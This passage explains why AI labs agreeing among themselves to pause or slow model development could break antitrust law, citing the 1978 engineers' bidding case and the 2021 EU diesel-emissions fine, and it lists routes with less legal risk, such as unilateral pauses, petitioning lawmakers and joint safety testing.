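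A safety motive is not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument and held that the society could not decide for itself that competition was harmful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Holding back a beneficial technology differs from pausing for safety, but the case shows that regulators will punish an agreement about technical development even if it does not cover prices.

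The authorities also have a practical reason for suspicion, because an agreement among today's leading labs on when anyone could train a larger model might protect their profits from newcomers. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics have raised the same objection to government limits on the pace of AI development.

Several routes carry less legal risk. A lab can decide on its own to pause and say so publicly, as OpenAI did, as long as the announcement is not a disguised offer to its rivals. Companies can jointly ask lawmakers to limit the pace of development, because US law protects petitions to the government. They can also collaborate on safety tests while keeping their launch plans private, much as the chip makers did with their roadmap. For a plan that goes further, they can ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends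 to challenge the plan. The letter would not bind the European Commission, so an international slowdown would probably need legislation or a treaty.
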